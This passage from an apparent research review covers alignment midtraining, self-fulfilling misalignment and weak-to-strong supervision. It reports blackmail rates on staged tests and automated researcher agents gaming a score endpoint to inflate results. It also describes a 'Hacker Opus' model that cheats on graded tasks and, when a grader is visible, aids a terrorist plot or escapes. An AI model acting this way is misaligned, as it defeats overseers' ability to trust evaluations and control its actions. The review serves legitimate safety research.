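Anthropic's documents covered a much wider range of values than self-preservation. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with stories about AIs behaving well. With a large, carefully built set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The constitution does not directly mention the staged tests, and the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

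Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and described how the AI set boundaries or stayed calm. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers chose the theme of good mental health because they expected a model to generalise from a mentally healthy character much as a healthy person would. They do not know whether this theme was necessary, and any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

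They also tested whether format mattered by turning each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and were less likely to invent things about it. Anthropic suggests that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat containing unfamiliar claims might teach it that the assistant makes things up. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour than on recall.

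A model that knows its constitution will not necessarily follow it. Google DeepMind found that its early midtrained models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. At Anthropic, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than the words. But their answers still differed between "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", a gap that even Claude Opus 4.5 showed. The documents had taught the models about a character called Claude, but the models did not fully treat that character as themselves.

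### Changing what a model expects of AIs

Documents can also change how a model predicts AI systems will behave. Pretraining text contains many stories about dangerous AIs, so a model told that it is an AI might behave like the AIs in those stories. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. For one of these models, the documents described AIs behaving well, and for the other, they described AIs behaving badly.

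The test gave each model a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' values or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For each of 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. They generated none for another 1,503 questions, which were drawn from a textbook. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

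| Text used in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good documents helped far more than removing bad ones. It also helped on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the right answers to particular questions. The evidence that bad documents do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% may both reflect little preference. Adding bad documents also made no difference on the textbook questions.

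The good documents still helped after fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Further training on Python and multiple-choice questions did not undo this benefit. Training on the documents reduced average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

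Changing the pretraining mix did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, every model became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix was consistently better than the others. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended absolute censorship.

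The persona calculation suggests that this kind of protection may be weak, because lowering the starting odds of a malicious persona can delay a shift to it without preventing it. If each bad example doubles the odds of that persona, ten more examples would cancel the effect of documents that cut its starting odds by a factor of a thousand.

### The same documents in a more capable model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs, another trained on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third skipped this stage. Fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, code and question answering then taught all three to reason, without any safety training.

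The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. In more realistic chats, the two models that had read documents got similar scores on all but two tests. On one of those two, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better. When the models worked as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI concluded that the effects of the documents tended to disappear after reasoning training.

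On every chat test, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as models trained on neither. The researchers hypothesise that reading about alignment failures may make them more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently in RL. If they are right, the subject of the documents mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well.

The other exception was a blackmail test, where the model that had read about well-behaved AIs did better. This is the chat test most like those that Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues used. One result among many could easily be chance, but the studies conflict less on the kind of behaviour they all measured than their headline results suggest.

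### Why do the results clash?

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What the documents describe | Later training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model's intended values and the reasons for them | Chats that follow the spec | 54% to 7% and 68% to 5% on staged email tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories about good AIs | General chats, and in some runs harmlessness RL | Blackmail from 65% to 19%, with gains lasting through RL |
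| Tice and colleagues | AIs choosing well in situations like the test | General fine-tuning and preference training, including safety examples | 9% misaligned choices, against 34% without the documents |
| OpenAI | The same kind of situations | Reasoning training without safety examples | Some effect on similar questions, no consistent effect on others |

One possible explanation is that stated principles generalise better than fictional scenarios. Many of Tice and colleagues' documents are about invented AIs, such as a data-centre monitor called Astra, and a model might learn how Astra behaves without applying it to itself. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) offers some support. The study used two sets of documents in favour of animal welfare, one saying that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals and the other not mentioning AI. The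 model trained on the first set became noticeably more compassionate.

Whether documents are fiction does not predict whether they will work. In one experiment at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues used only 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that followed the constitution, and misbehaviour on the staged tests fell significantly. Tice and colleagues tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, but these helped much less than documents about high-stakes choices. They suggest that this is because much of a novel is about other things, or because their small models could not apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dangerous situation.

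The later training seems a better explanation. If documents work by changing what a model learns from later examples, they need relevant examples to have an effect. Li and colleagues got their large effect only after adding chats that followed the spec, and the fine-tuning data of Tice and colleagues included 150,000 safety examples. OpenAI left safety training out to measure the effect of the documents alone, but this also removed the examples that might have made the documents useful. Putting OpenAI's three models through the same safety training would test this directly.

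How closely the tests resemble the documents also matters. OpenAI's effects were clearest on questions similar to the documents and faded as the tests became less similar. Li and colleagues tested self-preservation, which was also the subject of their documents. Anthropic's result is harder to explain by similarity because its documents covered so many subjects, but the company built both the documents and the tests, and its researchers tried many mixes.

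Google DeepMind's attempt is useful because its four safety tests differed from the training data in known ways. In one, an auditor model spent five turns trying to make Gemini violate a trait. In another, Gemini played a therapist whose client had delusions. Midtraining improved results on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning. But the team needed weeks to get any positive result, and early versions often damaged the model's abilities. The method can work outside Anthropic, but a failed attempt may reflect poor documents more than a flaw in the idea.

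### What survives further training?

Developers usually do a lot of training after midtraining, much of it to improve skills. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) says the evidence is mixed on whether the effects of midtraining survive this later training. The results are easier to understand when grouped by whether the later training supports the intended values, is unrelated to them or opposes them.

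At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues took versions of a small Claude model that had and had not been trained on constitution documents, and trained each with RL on tasks aimed at harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents stayed ahead. This is useful to a developer, but such RL supports the model's values and does little to push the model away from them. The researchers say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

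Later training on unrelated subjects can weaken the effect. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) took the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues had released and trained them further on harmless data unrelated to the tests. Misbehaviour rose back towards the original model's level, but more slowly in the model midtrained on the documents, so midtraining provided some protection, at least in this single run.

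Brazilek and Tidmarsh saw the effect fade faster. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 animal-welfare documents, and it scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning. A model trained on a similar number of chats about animals scored 40%. After further training on 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, the document-trained model scored 48% and the chat-trained model 42%. After 5,000, both scored about 52%. Part of the advantage disappeared because the chat-trained model improved. The comparison favoured the documents, since they supplied about 27 times as many tokens to learn from as the chats did.

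One effect did last through later instruction training. Models trained on documents about animals were also more compassionate towards people than models trained on documents about urban density. The animal documents never mentioned people, so this is a small example of a value spreading to a new subject, though the test of compassion towards people had only 15 questions.

When later training opposes the intended values, the documents offer little protection. Khursheed and colleagues found that character training slowed the learning of harmful behaviour in one setting, but by the end of RL the models misbehaved about as often as a model without it. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on other prompts during RL slowed this learning further but didn't stop it. In a second setting, where RL rewarded cheating on code, the models still learned to cheat on similar tasks. They cheated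 less than the original model on written tasks unlike those in training, so the earlier training still had some effect.

### Early or late?

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because of the order of training. They trained models that were already assistants on the documents, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models. Documents describing a model might shape it more easily if it doesn't yet have an established identity.

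The order of training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from base weights, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced the model's compassion. Li and colleagues also got their best-known results from models that were already assistants. In a forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that they did this only for the email tests, to see whether the method could improve finished models. The amount of text may matter as much as order, since Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million tokens of documents and Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million.

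Tice and colleagues found that the documents still worked when introduced late in training. After post-training, a model that had read them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had read them only in the last 1% of training. This would be convenient for developers, who could try different documents without pretraining a new model each time.

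A more direct comparison favours starting early. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of their pretraining documents. Each comment related the text to a constitution, as if the future assistant were reflecting on what it had read. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only at the end. Both then had the same fine-tuning.

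The researchers tested the models on dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug, and must report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking the drug. The model that had read the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one that read them late. In a smaller pair of models, the gap was only about 4 points. Reading the comments late gave no improvement on these dilemmas, but it did make the model better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

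This may explain why Tice and colleagues saw little benefit from starting early. Their questions closely resembled their documents, while starting early helped Minder and colleagues' models most on harder and less familiar tests. The split between values and refusals also matches the earlier evidence from Olmo 3.

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. When one task dominated early training, the network used largely separate parts for the two tasks. When both were equally common throughout, it used the same part for both, and training it to refuse one task then spilled over to the other much more. These networks are much simpler than language models, and copying symbols is very different from having values, but the result suggests that early training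 could affect how precisely later training can change behaviour.

Even values learned early depend on later training. Minder and colleagues' early model had an advantage on the dilemmas only when the fine-tuning examples expressed the same persona as the comments. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened the values of every model, although those that had read the comments from the start kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored most of what the models had lost. The largest model had only 3 billion parameters, and none went through RL.

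## Can a weak supervisor draw out what a stronger model knows?

In the experiments so far, developers could recognise good behaviour, so the examples and scores they gave a model were mostly right. Recognising good behaviour becomes harder once a model knows more than its supervisors. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, perhaps nobody can reliably tell whether the code is safe to run. Supervision would then consist of a few labels, some of them wrong. That might still be enough if the model already understands what the labels are about and only needs a little supervision to use that understanding.

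### A small model as the teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested this by using a small language model in place of human supervisors. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger base model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers to measure how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

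Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is (80 − 60) / (90 − 60), or about 0.67. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0. When the gap between teacher and ceiling is small, the measure exaggerates small differences. With the same teacher and a ceiling of 62%, a student at 61% would score 0.5.

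The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it could exceed 0.4 when the student was only a little stronger than the teacher, but it was close to zero with the smallest teachers. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people had preferred, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. This third task is the closest to real alignment training, because reward models make the same kind of prediction. Burns and colleagues could not explain why the PGR was so much lower on it.

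Adding a confidence loss, an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for being sure of its own predictions, improved the results on language questions. If the student thinks a statement is probably true but the teacher has labelled it false, ordinary training pushes the student towards "false", while the extra term pushes it towards "true". With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The confidence loss helped little, or did harm, when the student was only slightly stronger than the teacher.

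No method worked on all three tasks. In chess, results improved when each model taught a slightly larger one, in several small steps. For the preference task, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without telling it which replies people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

### Why the student can be right when the teacher is wrong

It seems odd that a model trained to reproduce a teacher's labels should end up more accurate than the teacher. A toy calculation in bits, with invented numbers, shows how it can happen. Suppose that a teacher labels 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 200 wrong, with no pattern to the mistakes. If the student already represents truth internally, the rule "label true statements as true" might take only 20 bits to specify, and it accounts for 800 of the labels. To reproduce the other 200, the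 student would also have to store which labels are wrong. That takes about

1,000 × (−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8) ≈ 722 bits.

A student can therefore use the concept of truth to fit most of the labels much more easily than it can learn the teacher's mistakes. If it learns to apply that concept before it learns the mistakes, it will be more accurate than its teacher.

The result changes if the mistakes have a pattern. Suppose the teacher marks a statement as true whenever it sounds confident, and this explains all 200 mistakes. A student that already recognises a confident tone might need only another 20 bits to learn the teacher's habit, so it will probably copy the mistakes. A habit that takes 1,000 bits to describe isn't worth learning from 1,000 labels, because it would save only 722 bits. With 10,000 labels it would save about 7,200, so more weak supervision could make the student worse.

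Burns and colleagues saw behaviour similar to minimising description length, although neural networks don't literally do this. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to memorise them. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR on language questions by about 0.15, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

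Mathematical work on simpler models supports the distinction between scattered and systematic mistakes. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student can filter out a teacher's random noise, but the teacher's blind spots limit how well the student can do. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes that the teacher must already be good and that the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

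*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) adds that the student's gain in accuracy is roughly equal to its "misfit", or how much it still disagrees with the teacher after training. This would be useful because researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. However, the result assumes that the student has better internal representations than the teacher, and a student can also disagree with its teacher because the student is wrong.

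### What pretraining contributes

If the student succeeds because it already has the right concept, it should fail to beat its teacher early in pretraining and succeed later. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hundreds of saved versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students beat their teachers only in the later versions, after a fairly sharp transition. They also tended to do better when the model represented concepts as simple directions in its internal state.

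Yao and colleagues explain this with a model in which *w* is the student's current direction and *v* is the direction of the true concept. Close enough to *v*, the gradient ∇*L* of the loss on the teacher's labels satisfies

⟨∇*L*(*w*), *w* − *v*⟩ ≥ μ‖*w* − *v*‖² − φ‖*w* − *v*‖.

A positive left-hand side means that, on average, training pulls the student towards the truth. The strength of that pull is μ, and φ limits how much the teacher's bias can distort it. The right-hand side is positive only while the student's distance from the truth is greater than φ/μ, so the student improves at first and then stalls at a distance that depends on the teacher's bias. The inequality holds only near the true concept, and a student that starts from random weights is almost certainly too far away. For the difficult concepts in this model, such a student would fail to learn even from correct labels.

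In some other mathematical models, students can beat their teachers without any pretraining. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations based on greater capacity, stronger limits on the size of the student's weights, and stopping training early. These may all contribute to the effect in language models, but they don't explain why it appears partway through pretraining.

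Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar dependence on pretraining in RL. They trained models on as few as eight problems, with partly wrong answer keys, or with rewards based only on the model's own outputs. A small Qwen model previously trained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematics kept improving on eight problems for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 points on a standard mathematics test. A copy trained on 2,048 problems did no better on mathematics at that point. A Llama model without that extra training had nearly mastered its eight problems after 55 steps, but gained only 10.8 points. It often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them, which suggests it was memorising.

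Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so an intervention on one model is more convincing evidence than a comparison of the two. Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama base model more pretraining on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. The model could then learn from all three kinds of weak supervision, which had failed before. The worked reasoning was essential and the extra pretraining strengthened its effect, so in this case knowledge from pretraining alone was not enough.

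### Labels without a teacher

If the student already knows the concept, it may not need a teacher at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had base models label their own training examples, using a method called internal coherence maximisation. It searches for labels that make sense together. The score for a set *D* of examples *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ is

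*U*(*D*) = α Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, the other labelled examples) − *I*(*D*),

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each label after reading all the others, *I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. The contradiction count stops the method from, for example, simply labelling everything true.

For example, the model might label the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, along with the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse can't both be true, which rules out some labellings. Of the rest, the one that favours honesty and correct code is the most predictable to the model, because both labels follow from the same idea of harmlessness. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.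 The model then trains on the resulting labels.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from people) |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

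The last task is the closest to supervising a model that knows more than people do, since human annotators got only about 60% right. Wen and colleagues also tried labels with the same number of mistakes placed at random, and these worked less well than the model's own labels. The model's own mistakes were probably less harmful because they were consistent with the model's existing concept of a correct answer.

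They then used the method to train an assistant from the Claude 4 Sonnet base model. The base model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and they trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train the assistant with RL. A reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus rated this assistant about as highly as an assistant trained with human labels. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. This is strong evidence that a base model can already judge replies well enough to train an assistant, though people still set the standard by asking which reply was "more helpful, harmless, and honest".

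The method cannot find a concept that the model could not guess from pretraining. When the researchers defined good poems as those containing the word "sun", it did no better than chance. A developer's intentions probably include some choices like this, which somebody has to state. Wen and colleagues suggest writing them in a constitution and having the model label which reply follows it better. In theoretical work, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) finds that such methods succeed when the pretrained model's expectations already approximate the real data well.

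### When another concept is more obvious

The opposite problem arises when another concept is more salient in the model than the one the developer wants. A Google DeepMind study, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), found that earlier unsupervised methods picked out the most prominent feature in a model's internal state, whether or not that feature represented knowledge.

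*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more methods and more realistic data. In one experiment, a Llama model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, probably because it is less salient. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

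The methods also assigned about as much confidence to judgements of political opinions as to judgements of mathematics. Most did poorly at identifying malicious computer commands after training on almost entirely safe examples, which are what a developer looking for rare misconduct would usually have. Combining several methods helped somewhat but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune models on self-generated labels as Wen and colleagues had, but they did test a related method that needs less compute. Their most worrying point is that these failures can go unnoticed, because a developer who has no correct answers can't see that the model has settled on the wrong concept.

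### From easy problems to hard ones

A developer can also avoid wrong labels by using only problems that people can solve. In some specialised areas of physics, even people with doctorates or studying for them get up to 40% of questions wrong, but they can label school physics accurately. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how far easy examples help with hard questions. Their measure resembles the PGR, but it starts from the strong model's score without any examples:

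(trained on easy − no examples) / (trained on hard − no examples).

Hase and colleagues found that training on easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard examples gave, across science, mathematics and general knowledge. For example, a Llama 2 model shown only mathematics problems with two or three steps could solve one with eight. Easy examples could be better than hard ones if the hard ones had more labelling mistakes. The researchers suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge from pretraining regardless of its difficulty, though they also saw signs that the benefit shrinks when the test questions are much harder than the training examples.

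Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got much less encouraging results. They estimated how hard each question is for models from the test results of thousands of them, using a formula from educational testing. A model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

They sorted the questions into ten levels and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. This mostly helped on nearby levels, and the models sometimes did worse on distant levels than they had before fine-tuning.

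Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little relation to difficulty for models, so some of Hase and colleagues' hard questions may have been easy for the model. But human difficulty matters more for supervision, because it determines which examples people can label. Kordi and colleagues started with models that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Hase and colleagues mostly used base models, so training on easy examples may have had less ability left to draw out in Kordi and colleagues' models.

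The training method and the form of the problem also matter. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on short planning problems helped with longer ones under every method except ordinary fine-tuning, and RL worked best. But training on a procedure in one form barely helped with the same procedure in a different form, and sometimes made performance worse. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), models that write solutions had trouble moving between difficulty levels in either direction. According to Kordi and colleagues' summary of that study, models that judge solutions can generalise across difficulty levels. If so, a developer might train a judge on easy problems and use it to supervise RL on hard ones.

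### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had nearly closed the gap between student and ceiling on one preference task. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each starting from a different research direction. The agents ran their own experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days, or 800 hours of agent time, they reached a PGR of 0.97 for about $18,000.

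Many of their ideas combined the teacher's labels with signs of what the student already knew. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, first searched inside the student, without using any labels, for a direction that gave opposite values to contradictory answers. It gave more weight to training examples where this direction matched the teacher's labels. It then adjusted the student so that its preference between two replies did not depend on their order. The method uses the same kind of consistency as those without a teacher, but the teacher's labels help to choose the right concept.

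The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. One trick was to change a single prediction and work out the correct answer from whether the score rose. Agents also trained from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best, and on code problems they simply ran the programs to see which worked. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks.

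Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where most of the human-tuned methods had scored around 0.2. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was weaker there.

The researchers tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system. The method had scored 0.78 on the small models, but here it gained only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out the base model's preferences because they asked it for a single letter and gave it no chance to reason first. The trial did not use the agents' best method, and nobody has shown whether that one would work on a large model. In August 2026 Anthropic followed this with a study in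 which Claude trained models to do better on public tests of alignment failures such as deception.

### Supervision without an answer key

All these experiments use tasks with known answers, or at least an agreed standard. Researchers need these to calculate the PGR, and the agents needed the PGR to choose among hundreds of attempts. A developer supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would have no such score, so they could not tell whether the confidence loss had corrected the teacher's mistakes or strengthened the student's own.

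Burns and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had probably read many questions like those in their tests, with good human answers. This may also have made its knowledge easier to draw out, and knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to reach. They found one encouraging sign in image recognition, where a student pretrained without labelled images still did much better than its teacher, an old image classifier.

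A small model's mistakes are also different from a person's. A large model has had little reason to learn how a small one goes wrong, but its pretraining text is full of human misconceptions. In the toy calculation, "say what the human supervisor would believe" could therefore be an easily learned rule that fits every label, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues worry that, for this reason, their results are too optimistic. The same difficulty applies to conduct, because "do whatever the supervisor would approve of" fits human ratings at least as well as "behave well" does.

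Finally, the students in these experiments had nothing to gain by misleading their teachers. A model with aims of its own could answer honestly only where its supervisor could check. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raises this possibility for subjects that the strong model knows and the weak one does not. Canavan and colleagues say that their tests don't cover models that deliberately interfere with attempts to draw out what they know. Researchers could train a student to give wrong answers only on questions its teacher cannot check, then see whether any of these methods recovers the right ones.

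## Where does trained behaviour fail to carry over?

A student model that answers honestly only where its teacher can check is still hypothetical. But researchers at Anthropic have produced roughly the reverse, a model that behaves well in ordinary use and cheats when it believes it is being graded. Claims (b) and (c) can fail in other ways too. The differences matter to developers because more examples of good behaviour would fix only some of these failures.

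### Cheating that stops at the edge of graded work

Developers teach models skills such as coding through RL on many automatically graded tasks. Some of these tasks are faulty, so a model can pass them only by cheating. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic investigated how faulty tasks affect a model's conduct. They trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes their study, which came out in August 2026.

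Hacker Opus cheated on many kinds of graded work, and it chose to hack when the researchers recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary Opus. It refused to help a user with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the open internet when someone encouraged it to. But the researchers could get it to do both by telling it that they would grade the task and making a grader clearly visible in its environment.

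This differs sharply from emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code changed a model's answers about dictators. RL can't explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues had also produced broad misalignment with it. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Hacker Opus resembles the model that wrote insecure code for a security course. A model that treats cheating as part of passing its training can learn to cheat without taking on the persona of a villain.

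The persona calculation gives a similar answer. A character who cheats only on graded tasks fits the faulty tasks as well as a general villain does, so which one the model learns depends on which was more plausible beforehand. Pretraining text probably contains many people who game exams or sales targets but are otherwise decent, which would make the narrow cheater more plausible. Claude's other training would too, because it supplies many examples of good conduct with no grader in view. In the experiment with bird names, extra examples also narrowed what the model learned.

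The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist has proposed a different boundary, between reflexes and plans. A reflex is something a model does without reasoning, such as promising that the third of three reasons is the one that matters, and it may persist after a user has objected many times. A plan to hack a website such as Hugging Face takes many steps, and the model chooses each one because it helps with the task at hand. Nostalgebraist expects reflexes to carry over from training to ordinary use, but not plans like this one, because hacking Hugging Face doesn't help with most other tasks. This fits Nostalgebraist's experience with two recent models, which were often overconfident but never tried to hack anything.

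The distinction would also explain why training on insecure code had such broad effects, since GPT-4o wrote the code without planning. It fits less well with Wang and colleagues' reasoning model, which sometimes named its bad persona while reasoning and then misbehaved on unrelated questions. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes cases by type of grader instead. A model can hack an automatic test, but it can only flatter or mislead a grader who applies looser written criteria. If models treat people as graders with looser criteria, users should see subtle misbehaviour more often than hacking.

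OpenAI calls behaviour "reward-seeking" when it depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. The company compares it to an image classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting disease. A reward-seeking model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Hacker Opus's good behaviour on ungraded requests is some evidence against a hidden aim, which would have had more opportunity to affect its behaviour there. This evidence is weak if the model suspected that those requests might be graded too.

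For claim (c), the result is mixed. After a lot of training in cheating, Claude still behaved well on ordinary requests but not on graded work. A developer who tested Hacker Opus only with ordinary requests would therefore have found nothing wrong with it. This boundary may be less reassuring in practice than it sounds, because real work often looks graded. For example, a coding assistant runs tests, and a sales agent may have a target to meet.

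### Good advice in the wrong place

Trained behaviour can also spread too far. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on advice that was sound in its original setting. The models then gave the same kind of advice in settings where it was harmful.

One training question is whether a wildlife survey should filter background signals out of its recordings or keep them for later analysis. The training answer recommends keeping everything, since better software may one day identify a faint call. The matching test question is whether a smart-home service should get explicit consent before keeping background signals from people's homes. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B recommended explicit consent and collecting as little data as possible. Afterwards, it recommended preserving the raw recordings, and one of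 its reasons was that background noise can reveal when a home is occupied. It also said the homeowner should control the archive.

The researchers built two more pairs of subjects in the same way. In the first, they trained models on choosing animals by sex for breeding and tested them on equality between men and women. In the second, they trained models on factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from high cliffs, and tested them on safety advice for people. For each pair, a language model wrote 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. The researchers removed the training examples that a second model classified as misaligned, generally less than 1%. The table gives the share of misaligned answers across two Qwen and two Llama models.

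| Subject of the test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety (Qwen models) | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| Physical safety (Llama models) | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

The damage was mostly confined to the matching subject. On the questions that Betley and colleagues used to detect emergent misalignment, no fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. The internal directions associated with the three kinds of misalignment were also nearly unrelated to one another, so the models had not learned a general tendency to do harm.

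Bakman and colleagues trace the problem to how similar the two sets of questions look inside the model. Suppose that *h* is the model's internal state after reading a question, and that a layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*. If fine-tuning adds Δ*W* to the weights, the layer's output changes by

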